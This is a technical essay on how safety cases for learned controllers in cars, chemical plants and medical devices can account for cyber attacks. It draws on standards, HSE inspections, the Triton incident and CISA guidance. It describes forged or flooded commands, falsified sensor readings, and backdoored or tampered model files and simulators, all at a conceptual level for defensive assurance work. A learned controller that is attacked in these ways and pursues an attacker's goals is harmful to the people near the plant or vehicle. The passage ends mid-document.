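ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers applying it rate each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (whether the driver could avoid the harm). Together, these ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. Since 2018, the standard has required communication channels between the functional safety and cyber security teams, but the teams decide most of what they share.

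Severity ratings transfer easily between the two assessments. Exposure and controllability ratings are harder to transfer, because an attacker can wait until the vehicle is on a wet bend to attack, and a driver who could cope with weak brakes might not cope if the speed reading were also false.

An attack can also invalidate the assumptions behind the safety assessment. According to University of York guidance on PAS 11281, a British code of practice for connected vehicles, security concerns could change the system's boundaries, which systems could affect safety, who the stakeholders are, and whether the design's safety assumptions hold. For example, the entertainment unit belongs in the safety assessment if an intruder can use it to reach the brake network, even though the safety engineers may have left it out because it has no role in braking. Industry will probably find the code challenging,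 according to the guidance.

For automated driving, the results must also be included in a safety case. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyber attacks not undermine the system and accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as demonstrating this. The link between security and safety is very weak, because the manufacturer does not have to explain how the protections relate to particular hazards. The UN's broader draft regulation on automated driving systems puts more weight on the safety case, which it would require along with an audited safety management system, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service. A vote was scheduled for June 2026, and a regulation adopted then would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest.

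ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, an interim form of standard that ISO reviews after three years. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover training data and the errors of learned components. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument, but ISO/SAE 21434 remains the main standard for deliberate attacks.

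A carmaker could therefore follow all of these standards and still not know how its controller responds to a forged radar reading. The security team might stop after rating the attack path to the radar, and the safety team might test only radar errors that occur without an attack.

### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Johnson and Kelly designed their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) to make the links between safety and security assessments explicit. Under what they call "independent co-assurance", the safety and security teams keep their own methods, standards and staff, but commit in advance to exchanging specified information at synchronisation points.

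Johnson's thesis gives five steps for linking safety and security assessments. The safety and security teams first agree on shared goals, a dictionary of terms and the synchronisation points. The dictionary can define "likelihood" in two ways, one based on failure records and the other on judgements about attackers, as long as both teams understand the difference. Each team then models its own assessment process and writes its own argument, recording any gaps. At the synchronisation points, the teams link their results, for example by connecting an attack path to the hazard it could cause. Finally, they update the links whenever either team learns something new.

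Johnson prescribes no particular number of synchronisation points. For a learned controller, a reasonable set might look like this:

| Stage | Safety team provides | Security team provides |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Hazards, their severity, and equipment it assumes to be independent | Threat model and outside connections |
| Design | Time limits, fallback modes and the input errors it plans to test | Attack paths to each hazard, and how far an attacker could alter each input |
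| Before approval | The controller's behaviour with those altered inputs | Results of attack tests and known weaknesses |
| In service | Unexplained failures and near misses | New vulnerabilities and planned patches |

The design stage matters most here. Once the security team specifies which readings an attacker could alter, and by how much, the safety team can run the trained controller on the altered readings instead of guessing what they might be.

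The framework then requires an argument about interaction risks, which arise when one team's work affects the other's. In Johnson's insulin pump example, the safety engineers have a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to an overdose, including a malicious command to the pump. The security engineers have an attack tree for that command, in which restricted access to the pump's wired connection blocks the attacker. If somebody finds a way around that restriction, the engineers can see at once from the link between the trees that an attacker could cause an overdose, and they must reopen the corresponding claim in the safety argument. In the lecture slides *Rise of the Robots* (Johnson, 2021), that claim is that the designers have mitigated every identified attack that could cause dangerously low blood sugar through excess insulin.

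The example is fairly easy because both diagrams already contain the same event. For a learned controller, the two diagrams may have no event in common. The safety team might list "brakes too late" as a failure, while the security team lists "alters radar reading by two metres", and only a test can show whether the altered reading leads to late braking.

### A partial evaluation and new guidance

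The evidence for SSAF is encouraging but limited. Johnson tried parts of it in several case studies, and participants in workshops with regulators found it helpful for spotting gaps and communicating between safety and security. Independent researchers applied its linking method to an autonomous infusion pump and to security decoys, which suggests that people other than its inventor can use it, though they used only a small part of the framework. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework(SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) applied it to requirements from IEC 61508 and Common Criteria, a general security standard, but this was not a full engineering project either.

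Johnson also compared SSAF with seven other approaches on five capabilities, and only SSAF received full marks. She acknowledges that the comparison could be biased because she made it herself, from published documents. A better test would give the same kind of project to two teams, one using SSAF and the other a rival method, and compare the results. Johnson describes such a test but could not run it, and she makes only "a small claim" that the framework produces more robust arguments.

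The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional group, has since turned the framework into practical guidance. Its *Security Informed Safety* (March 2025) builds on the IET's code of practice and uses SSAF to structure a combined argument from the two assessments. Later that year, SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* was working on how to evaluate risks where safety and security meet, including trade-offs between them. It had paused its project to map safety and security terms, so projects that adopt the guidance will have to write their own version of the shared dictionary that is part of SSAF's first step.

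### A security fix that delays the brakes

Johnson's slides list an established analysis technique for most kinds of interaction, but the entry for conflicts between safety and security controls is "ad-hoc". The slides also don't specify when exchanges between the teams should take place.

Suppose a car's learned controller decides when to brake and sends each command to the brake unit over an internal network. The security team finds that an intruder who gained access to the entertainment unit could forge the command. It proposes that the controller attach a cryptographic code to every command and that the brake unit check the code before acting. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

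The safety case claims that the brakes start to act within 150 milliseconds of the controller's decision. Without the check, the worst case is 140 milliseconds. The check usually adds 2 milliseconds, which would be acceptable, but it can add 25 when the processor is busy, which raises the worst case to 165. A safety team told only the usual figure would approve the fix even though it can push the delay past the 150-millisecond limit.

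At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), an extra 25 milliseconds carries the car 0.75 metres further before it begins to slow. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and would previously have stopped just short of an obstacle, its speed on impact is now:

v = √(2 × 8 × 0.75) ≈ 3.5 metres per second, or about 12 km/h

The safety team has to revise more than this timing claim. The brake unit might now reject a genuine command, perhaps because a garage has fitted a replacement part with the wrong key. The car may not brake if the unit ignores commands that fail the check, but obeying them would make the check useless, so the teams have to choose the response together. If the controller was trained in a simulator with the shorter delay, the safety team also needs to test it again across the full range of new delays and perhaps retrain it.

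The security team has to revise its assessment too. The fix makes forgery much harder, but it also lets an intruder keep the brake unit busy checking a flood of junk messages. The table uses the example points and risk matrix from the annexes of ISO/SAE 21434, with a severe safety impact in every case.

| What the attacker needs | Forged command before the fix | Forged command after the fix | Flood of junk messages after the fix |
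|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Total points | 18 | 41 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 | 5 |

On these ratings, the fix cuts the risk of forgery from 4 to 2 but leaves the car open to a flooding attack with a risk of 5. A security team that reassessed only the forgery attack would record an improvement and miss the flooding risk.

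One solution is a dedicated chip that checks each message within 5 milliseconds, even during the fastest flood the network can carry. The worst-case delay falls to 145 milliseconds, back within the limit. The safety team then adds failures of the chip to its analysis, and the security team rates the flooding attack again. The teams also need to add a claim to their joint argument, that checking commands never delays the brakes beyond 150 milliseconds, even during a flood. To support it, they would have to run the attack on the real network and measure when the brakes respond, a test that neither assessment would have required before the fix.

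## Industrial plants: protection that does not depend on the controller

In the braking example, both teams had to study the controller's commands closely because the car had nothing else to stop it in time. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants assume that the control system will sometimes be wrong, so they usually install separate equipment to prevent an accident when it is. If this equipment works whatever the controller does, the safety case needs to claim very little about a learned controller. The approach fails if an attacker can also disable the separate equipment, and in 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant.

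### Why leave the controller out of the safety claim

Suppose a chemical company trains a controller for a reactor that runs a heat-producing reaction. The controller sets the flow of raw material and cooling water, and the reactor produces more than it did under the old control loop. If the controller adds raw material too fast or cools too little, the temperature and pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. As with the fuel tank policy, a reviewer can't predict the controller's response to every combination of readings, and an attacker might forge those readings or replace the model file.

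A relief valve on top of the vessel opens when the pressure overcomes a spring. Engineers can calculate how much vapour the valve will pass, test the spring on a bench and inspect the valve every year. The valve has no software and no network connection, so it responds the same way whether the pressure rose because the controller was poorly trained, a reading was forged or a password was stolen. It also works against attacks on the controller that nobody has thought of yet. The company can retrain the controller every month without rewriting this part of the safety case, as long as the pumps and valves the controller commands stay the same.

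Protection that does not depend on the controller provides stronger assurance than any amount of testing of the controller could, because test results apply only to one version of the model and to the attacks that the testers tried. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

The argument holds only if the protection can cope with the worst that the controller can physically do, which may be worse than the designers assumed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loss of cooling produces 3 kilograms of vapour a second and the relief valve can pass 4. An attacker who stops the cooling and also doubles the feed might produce 6. Even with the valve fully open, the vessel would gain 2 kilograms of vapour a second and the pressure would keep rising. Engineers could fit a larger valve, or a fixed restriction in the feed pipe that limits the flow whatever the controller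 commands.

### Finding the hazards and adding layers

Engineers and operators usually look for such hazards in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through the plant drawings section by section and combine each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more temperature" in the reactor, they would list the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

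A conventional HAZOP tends to overlook attackers. Butcher, an inspector at the safety regulator HSE, notes in his presentation *Cyber Security* (2019) that safety engineers can consider causes one at a time, whereas an attack may combine several failures. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, give the example of an attacker who makes pumps oscillate while the sensors give false readings. They recommend inviting security specialists to HAZOP meetings and asking whether an attacker could cause a condition the team had dismissed as not credible.

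The safeguards that come out of the study form protection layers. For the reactor, these might be:

- an alarm that prompts the operator to cut the feed;
- a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, computer and shut-off valve, that closes the feed at a set temperature;
- the relief valve;
- a containment wall and an emergency plan, which limit the harm if the vessel leaks.

Engineers often give each layer of protection a numerical credit for reducing risk, on the assumption that the layers fail independently. They can give the learned controller no credit, but it still affects the risk, because a controller that keeps driving the reactor towards its limits gives the other layers more chances to fail.

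IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Purewal, another HSE inspector, describes its second edition as HSE's benchmark for these systems. Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment. In *Cyber Security*, a paper from the engineering company ABB, Allen (2022) notes that the standard does not explain exactly how to address cyber security. StJohn-Green and Wetherill add that it does not prescribe when to do the assessment. They want operators to repeat it whenever a newly discovered vulnerability undermines it, not only at fixed intervals. As the clause stands, plants could respond with anything from a short checklist to a detailed analysis of routes into the safety system.

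### Zones, conduits and security levels

Allen notes that IEC 61511 refers readers to IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers using IEC 62443 divide a plant's equipment into zones, which are groups with similar security needs, connected by communication paths called conduits. The reactor's learned controller and operator screens might share one zone, while the safety instrumented system has its own. A single conduit between them would carry status readings out of the safety system but no commands into it. If the controller's supplier sends new versions of the model over the internet, that path is also a conduit and needs its own protection.

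The engineers then choose a target security level for each zone, according to the kind of attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems |
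| 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources, similar knowledge and strong motivation |

This gives reviewers a stated level of attacker to check the plant's design against, which the shipping code does not provide. But the levels correspond to lists of required security functions, so, like the classification societies' rules for ships, they are better evidence of what the company installed than of how well the plant would withstand an attack.

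*Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a white paper by Capula, which advises on industrial cyber security, recommends asking five questions about each hazard: what the hazard is, which attack paths could influence it, which security level it needs, which controls achieve that level, and where the evidence is. These questions would fit easily into a safety case. Capula also holds that security levels must align with safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a safety function has to work. This is less convincing, because a less reliable trip that shares a network with the office may need far more network security than a very reliable trip built from relays with no network connection.

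### What HSE found at British plants

Under Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, the operator of a dangerous site must "take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents". The regulations set a goal, so inspectors needed a benchmark for cyber security. HSE published one in March 2017 as operational guidance OG86, mainly for inspectors, though operators can use it too.

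In an OG86 assessment, as Allen describes it, the team groups the site's equipment into zones and identifies those that help prevent a major accident or the loss of an essential service. A zone is "critical" if it does this directly and "relevant" if it does so indirectly. The team then considers who might attack each of these zones and how, and chooses countermeasures. In Allen's example, the control system and the safety instrumented system are both critical, but the buffer network between the plant and the outside is not, and the team leaves it out when considering countermeasures. This omission is questionable, since an intruder may well pass through the buffer to reach the safety system.

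OG86 does not allow operators to rely on the safety system alone. Butcher explains that an attack is a new cause of accidents and can also make several existing protections fail together, so operators cannot "just protect the SIS" (safety instrumented system). An attacker might also hamper maintenance and the emergency response by disabling the electrical power, phones or work permit database. HSE therefore wants basic controls across all relevant systems, with special attention to critical ones.

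HSE tested its OG86 guidance in trial inspections between November 2017 and May 2018. The *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* gives the results as counts out of eight operators, from industries that included chemicals, refining, pipelines and industrial gases. Each operator sent documents in advance. Two specialist inspectors then spent a day at the site, or two days at a large one, and compared its arrangements with the guidance.

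No operator met every objective. Operators did best on technical measures such as separate control networks, although inspectors still found unnecessary connections at the boundary. Most lacked adequate arrangements for withdrawing access from people who no longer needed it. Some were installing new systems on Windows 7, which would lose support within two years.

For a safety case, HSE's most important finding is that operators' cyber risk assessments were in general inadequate because they did not consider major accidents. Most operators had attempted an assessment, but many recognised only a business risk, or none. They had often chosen countermeasures from an internal standard without asking which hazard each one was meant to prevent. A safety case built on these assessments would have included evidence that firewalls were in place, but no argument for how they helped prevent an explosion.

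The trial was small and is now more than eight years old. HSE had published OG86 only months before it began, so nobody could expect full compliance. But the operators were volunteers, and some took part because they believed they were ahead of their industry. HSE expected other operators to be worse on average, and thought the sector would probably need many years to manage the risk properly.

HSE issued a second edition of its OG86 guidance in late 2018 and is now moving to IEC 62443. In their talk *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*, HSE principal inspectors Evans and Buttrick (2025) presented the move as a change in the regulatory benchmark. Capula, which has services to sell, gives the starting date as 1 April 2026 for "Tier one" COMAH sites that need enhanced security. HSE's web page still presented OG86 as its guidance in January 2026. The transition may not be complete, since exida's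 notice for training in September 2026, *OG-0086 is being phased out*, refers to it in the present tense.

### Triton: an attack on the protection itself

A modern safety instrumented system is usually a computer, and engineers program it from another computer. In 2017, attackers took over the workstation that engineers used to program Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They used it to send their own code to the controllers. Security researchers call the malware Triton or Trisis.

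A Triconex controller has a physical key switch that hackers cannot turn remotely. When the key is in the "run" position, new programs cannot be loaded over the network, but staff at this plant had left the key in the "program" position.

The controller runs three processors in parallel and checks that they agree. According to StJohn-Green and Wetherill, the attackers seem to have made a mistake that triggered this check and revealed their presence. The controllers shut the plant down and no major accident followed. StJohn-Green and Wetherill reason that nobody would spend so much time and skill attacking a safety system except to achieve something larger, such as a major accident. This is a fair inference, though the attack ended before the attackers' intentions became clear.

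Capula describes a similar attack on a furnace. The furnace has a temperature control loop, an operator alarm and an automatic trip that shuts off the burner, and the plant's safety analysis treats these as independent. An intruder on the engineering workstation delays the trip, raises its temperature limit and keeps the operator's screen looking normal. When the furnace overheats for some ordinary reason, all three layers fail. The scenario is realistic, but Capula overstates its case by calling it "a direct parallel" to Triton, in which the safety controllers did shut the plant down. One of the changes Capula lists would also help the defenders, because requiring only one of three sensors to trigger the trip, instead of two, makes a shutdown more likely.

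The plant ended up in a safe state because the attackers made an error. Supporters of separate protection can reasonably cite that outcome, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if the next group tested its code properly. Triton undermines the claim that having its own sensors and processor makes a safety system independent. A safety case that leaves out the learned controller also has to show who can reprogram the safety system, from which machine, and how anyone would notice a change.

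StJohn-Green and Wetherill report that, after the attack, at least one vendor advised customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network. They also doubt vendors' claims that a combined control and safety system can be independent enough, because such claims depend on assumptions about undiscovered vulnerabilities.

### Safeguards that no network message can defeat

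Engineers can respond to Triton by going back through the HAZOP with an attacker in mind. For each scenario, they ask whether somebody could cause it over the network and whether the same person could also disable every safeguard. If the answer to both is yes, they add a safeguard that works without software, or set a demanding security level for the equipment involved. This kind of study is sometimes called a security PHA review, after "process hazard analysis". For the reactor and its neighbouring equipment, the results might look like this:

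| Scenario an attacker could cause | Safeguards in programmable equipment | Safeguard out of network reach | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor overheats and bursts | Alarm, temperature trip | Relief valve | Check its capacity against the worst combined commands |
| Storage tank overflows | Alarm, level trip | None | Add a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve |
| Toxic gas escapes because the gas-cleaning pump stops | Gas alarm, pump trip | None | Add a flow switch wired to cut the reactor feed |

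The method uses work the plant has already done, and its results are easy to put in a safety case. For the storage tank, the claim that an attacker cannot cause an overflow through the network would rest on a wiring drawing and a test of the float switch.

Entries in the column "out of network reach" need careful checking. A hard-wired trip is still exposed if technicians can recalibrate its digital sensor over the network, because an attacker could change the range so that a full tank reads as half full. A relief valve stops protecting the vessel if an attacker can remotely close a motorised valve beneath it. It also protects only against excess pressure, and if the vapour is toxic, releasing it may harm people nearby. Someone on site could still tamper with any of these devices by hand, so the safety argument also depends on locks, guards and staff vetting.

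Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, starts with the consequences that an organisation could not tolerate. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will eventually get in. The team picks a handful of the worst events, maps the equipment, people, suppliers and documents that each event involves, and works out step by step how an attacker would cause it. The team then changes the design to make the event impossible or much less severe, or at least to interrupt the attack.

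At the reactor, the team might find that an attacker would need to know the relief valve's capacity, which appears in a report that a contractor keeps online. The team could restrict the report, but a smaller feed pipe would be more reliable because it limits the flow even if the attacker has read everything. The pipe might also reduce output, so the company would have to decide how much production to give up. The Idaho method takes a lot of expert time and covers only a few events, whereas the HAZOP review covers every scenario in less depth. A plant with a learned controller could sensibly start with the review and use the Idaho method only for the scenarios with the worst outcomes.

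### What nine agencies advise on AI in plants

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and has four principles:

- understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely;
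- consider whether AI suits the job, or whether an established technology would do it;
- set up governance and assurance, including tests away from the live plant;
- build in oversight and fail-safe practices.

CISA and its partners say that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and may not meet the safety standards industrial plants require. Their strongest warning is about language models, which can make up plausible but false information. They write that these models and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It is unclear whether this warning also covers small trained controllers.

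They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Problems with a system that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them, which is also a reason to doubt that a human is an adequate safeguard. If the reactor can overheat dangerously in two minutes, nobody can usefully approve each movement of the cooling valve. A workable arrangement would be for a person to approve the temperature target and permitted range, the controller to act within them, and the separate trip to handle anything faster.

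CISA also advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below a safe level. It gives no figures, but a reactor might return to its old control loop if the temperature strays more than 5 degrees from its target for a minute. An attacker who forges the temperature reading can keep it within those 5 degrees while the vessel overheats, so the threshold needs a sensor that the controller does not use. CISA suggests alternative sensors as a check, including the operators' own senses.

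Another recommendation is to push data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving it standing access back in. This suits the predictive maintenance tool that CISA uses as an example, since it only reads data and makes recommendations. A learned controller has to send commands to valves, and if it ran in a supplier's cloud, those commands would need a path into the plant. The advice is therefore much easier to follow with a controller that runs on site. Model updates would still have to be brought in, perhaps on a drive that staff have checked.

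The guidance also tells operators to add the AI system's new failure states, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. This could easily become a paperwork exercise, but it fills a gap, because the reactor's HAZOP probably has an entry for "controller stops" and none for "controller keeps running but follows someone else's goals". Adding the second entry would prompt the team to ask which safeguards still work when the controller's actions are working against them.

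### Can the plant run without the controller?

A trip or relief valve needs to work for only a few minutes, but a fallback may have to run the plant for days while specialists clean the computers and work out whether they can trust the model again. A safety case that relies on operators reverting to manual control therefore needs evidence that the plant has enough skilled staff to run it manually for that long.

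CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A controller that performs well could make this problem worse. If it runs the reactor closer to its limits than any operator would, staff will have little experience of those conditions and may have to take over in them. The company could reduce this risk by moving the reactor further from its limits before handing control back, and by scheduling regular shifts without the AI.

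HSE's trial inspections did not concern AI, but they give some reason to doubt that operators could recover from a cyber incident. Most of the volunteer operators had some kind of backup, but in most cases they had not tested whether they could restore their systems from it. Most had also not planned any cyber incident exercises. A reviewer should ask for the record of a drill in which staff switched off the learned controller at short notice and ran the plant safely for as long as the recovery plan assumes.

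Shutting down a plant does not always end the danger. A waterworks that stays shut can leave a city without clean water, and some chemical processes need cooling long after the feed stops. An attacker could also cause harm by repeatedly triggering the protection to force shutdowns, since restarting a large plant carries its own risks.

### Ships and vehicles may have no simple safe state

The reactor is a favourable case because closing the feed and releasing the pressure usually makes it safer. But stopping a car's engine in the middle lane of a motorway does not make the car safe, a ship that loses power in a narrow channel may drift aground, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

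Simple protection can still help in some cases. A speed limiter can cap how fast a delivery robot moves, and a mechanical stop can limit how far a rudder turns. But a rudder angle that is correct in open water may put the ship on the rocks in a harbour, and a spring or float cannot detect the difference. Equipment that takes over the steering needs data on the ship's position, its surroundings and where it can safely go. It may therefore need many of the same sensors as the learned controller, and an attacker who falsifies their readings may mislead both systems. Designers of ships and vehicles often use a run-time monitor instead, a component that checks the controller's commands and can override them, but the monitor is usually software and needs its own assurance.

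## A single safety case that covers attacks

The approaches described so far handle attacks separately from the main safety argument, through a shipping company's procedures, a carmaker's security assessment, or a plant's separate trips and valves. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argued that attacks belong in the safety case itself. They proposed taking an existing case and checking whether each claim in it would still hold under deliberate attack. The hazards would usually stay the same, but much of the argument and evidence would change.

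### Why a safety case that ignores attackers is incomplete

If people might attack a system, evidence about worn parts and honest mistakes supports only part of the claim that it is acceptably safe. Engineers used to assume that nobody could reach the system, because it ran on unusual hardware or because an "air gap" separated it from outside networks. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argue that the air gap often does not exist and that manufacturers now build safety systems from commodity computers and standard network equipment.

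Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protecting infrastructure, takes a similar view. NPSA's *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* advises engineers to treat the whole system as open to cyber attack unless they can guarantee its isolation. It also explains that attackers don't usually create new hazards, but can make existing ones much more likely, including ones that engineers had dismissed as too unlikely to matter.

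A safety case that leaves out attacks can therefore be wrong as well as incomplete. A separate security report on the fuel tank might mention the shared maintenance laptop, but someone who reads only the safety case will still believe that the controller and the switch fail independently.

Some standards already require part of this. According to NPSA, IEC 61508 calls for engineers to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" in their hazard analysis. EN 50129, a European standard for railway electronics, requires the safety case to describe how the developers evaluated security threats to safety functions and protected against them. There is also a commercial reason for a single case. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in an article also called *Security-Informed Safety*, point out that customers don't want to pay twice for assurance or discover late in a project that safety and security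 conflict.

### From an ordinary case to a security-informed one

The 2013 method has four steps:

1. State the existing safety case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Review how an attack could affect each claim, starting from the top.
3. Look for security controls that could support the affected claims.
4. Review what those controls do to the design, and repeat the process.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud demonstrate the approach by outlining a case for a small device, such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. The top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service acceptably. They split this claim into one about the present and one about the future. For a pump to be acceptable now, the hospital has to configure it correctly and train its staff. The pump also has to match an example that somebody has evaluated and that is safe. For the pump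 to remain acceptable, somebody or something has to detect and respond to later events, such as a failed component.

Most of the claims survive the second step with similar wording, but they now cover much more.

| Claim | Concern in the original case | What an attacker adds |
|---|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | Safe and reliable operation, often in an unstated environment | An explicit threat model; claims that the device protects confidential information and doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems |
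| It will remain acceptable | Component failures and changes in its surroundings | Malicious events, more capable attackers and weakening defences |
| Its configuration is correct | The right settings | Independent checks and limits on access to the configuration tools |
| The supplied device is equivalent to the evaluated one | Small changes between versions | Substitution or tampering in the supply chain |
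| The developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Weaknesses in the product | Weaknesses at every stage of its life and in every organisation involved, including tampering with tools and evidence |

Confidentiality belongs in a safety case because a stolen design document can show an attacker how to cause an accident, and a valuable control algorithm can give someone a reason to break in. A learned controller's model file is both valuable and useful for planning an attack.

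For the third step, they take ten security controls, including account management and separation of duties, from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue and match them to the claim about correct configuration. This is the weakest part of the demonstration, because a match shows that a control is relevant to the claim, but not that it would stop the attacker in the threat model. To rely on separation of duties, the hospital would have to argue that one bribed technician cannot change the pump's dose limit alone, and show from a test that the pump requires a second person's approval.

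In the fourth step, the engineers look for controls that create new dangers. Suppose the pump requires a password to change the dose and locks for ten minutes after five wrong attempts. This makes guessing harder, but a flustered nurse could be unable to reduce a dangerous dose, and an intruder could lock every pump on the ward by entering wrong passwords. The engineers might exempt the stop button from the password check. They would then have to repeat the assessment, because anyone who reaches the pump could now interrupt the treatment. NPSA's general rule is that safety takes precedence unless the risks of an insecure system are too great. It also wants organisations to record each conflict and why they resolved it as they did.

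Alongside the four steps, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud run an eight-step risk assessment. The team defines the system and its surroundings, identifies possible attackers, and adds detail to its models of the system where the threats require it. After a preliminary analysis, it works out specific attack scenarios and matches them to the attackers who could carry them out. It then decides on further safeguards and reports the results. The later steps concentrate on the worst consequences and on differences from the existing safety analysis, so the team doesn't have to repeat that analysis.

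### Stating how capable the attacker is

The 2013 paper calls for a threat model but doesn't provide a scale for grading attackers. *Integrating Security within the Safety Demonstration of a Smart Device* (Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, 2017) provides one for instruments in nuclear plants, based on the capability an attacker needs to cause a given failure.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| A | Someone without access to the system, such as an unskilled person running other people's attack programs |
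| B | Someone with physical access, such as an engineer who plugs in a maintenance console without authorisation, or a worker whose laptop is infected |
| C | Someone with basic security knowledge, standard tools for the industry and public information about the system |
| D | An expert with customised tools, equipment for practising the attack, proprietary information and influence over knowledgeable insiders |
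| E | An expert who can also build new tools and large test beds, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders |

With such a scale, a vague claim like "the pump is secure" becomes "an attacker at level C or below cannot change the dose limit". A reviewer can challenge this claim by asking which level C attacks the testers tried and why the hospital stopped at C. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues expect government agencies to advise on the choice of level.

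The levels describe attackers at a particular time. NPSA warns that attacks available only to governments today are likely to become easier as others package them into tools. An attack that needs a level D expert when the hospital buys the pump might need only a level A amateur to attack the same pump five years later. This is why the claim about the future is so demanding. Safety engineers have always planned for parts that wear out, but the nuclear paper notes that security controls also decay, citing cryptographic functions that no longer protect data. A plant that expects to use an instrument for decades may therefore have to replace it early or choose a design that staff can update.

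### The tested device and the delivered device

Assessors usually examine one unit of a device, and the customer installs another. Without deliberate deception, matching part numbers and version records are reasonable evidence that the two units are equivalent, but an attacker in the supply chain can change the software and keep the part number.

For nuclear instruments, Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues suggest buying anonymously or with some randomness, so that suppliers don't know which devices will go to a nuclear site. They also suggest checking digital signatures on the software and testing the same devices that the plant will use. Testing those devices gives the most direct evidence, but the tests need to be cheaper and repeatable.

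A learned controller is easier to check in one respect, because engineers can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file they tested with that of the installed file. A match shows that the weights are identical. It doesn't show that the camera, processor or surrounding software is the same, and it doesn't reveal a backdoor that somebody planted before the tests.

The evidence also needs protection. A compromised software tool might insert malicious code into the product, and a dishonest tester might leave a finding out of the report. Safety standards already require developers to justify trust in their tools, but mainly to guard against accidental errors. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues want the case to include an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, with a separate claim for each organisation that supplied evidence if necessary. The tools for a learned controller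 include the simulator. Someone who alters it could corrupt both the training and the tests, and every test record would still look normal.

Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that engineers who test a model are replacing a claim about the real system with a claim about the model, so they have to show that the model, its use and its environment are realistic. Their example is Hugo Teso, who in April 2013 used a flight simulator to show that he could take control of an aircraft with an Android phone. They contend that a proper security-informed case would have shown that his set-up was unrealistic, though they don't supply the analysis. A developer who tests a learned controller only against simulated attacks also has to show that the simulation is realistic.

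### Resilience within and beyond the design basis

A system's design basis is the set of events that engineers decide it must withstand. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud distinguish resilience to threats within the design basis from resilience to threats beyond it. Threats beyond it include those the engineers knew about but considered not credible, and those nobody foresaw.

If the pump's design basis stops at level C, the safety case should show that level C attacks don't lead to an overdose. The evidence might include attack tests and a mechanical limit on the flow. The safety case cannot show the same for level E attacks, but it can still make a claim about the response, for example that a nurse would notice the wrong dose within five minutes and could continue the treatment by hand. A drill would provide the evidence for this. NPSA likewise suggests that engineers may have to assume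 that some attacks, such as those by governments, cannot be prevented, and rely on resilience and incident management to maintain safety.

The 2013 paper holds that traditional safety methods address only threats within the design basis. This is too harsh, since a large enough relief valve, for example, also works against attacks that nobody imagined. But the criticism is fair for systems that protect mainly by stopping. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that many railways and power plants have such systems, and that an attacker can deny service by triggering the stop. A safety case that treats every stop as a success therefore leaves out the harm to passengers stranded in a tunnel or patients who depend on the power supply.

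Attackers can target recovery as well. Netkachova and Bloomfield describe the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which disconnected 30 substations and cut power to about 80,000 customers. The attackers also disrupted telephone systems and wiped computers. A recovery plan that assumes working telephones would fail in such an attack, so the threat model has to cover the fallback and the people who operate it.

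### Nuclear instruments, railways and a research vehicle

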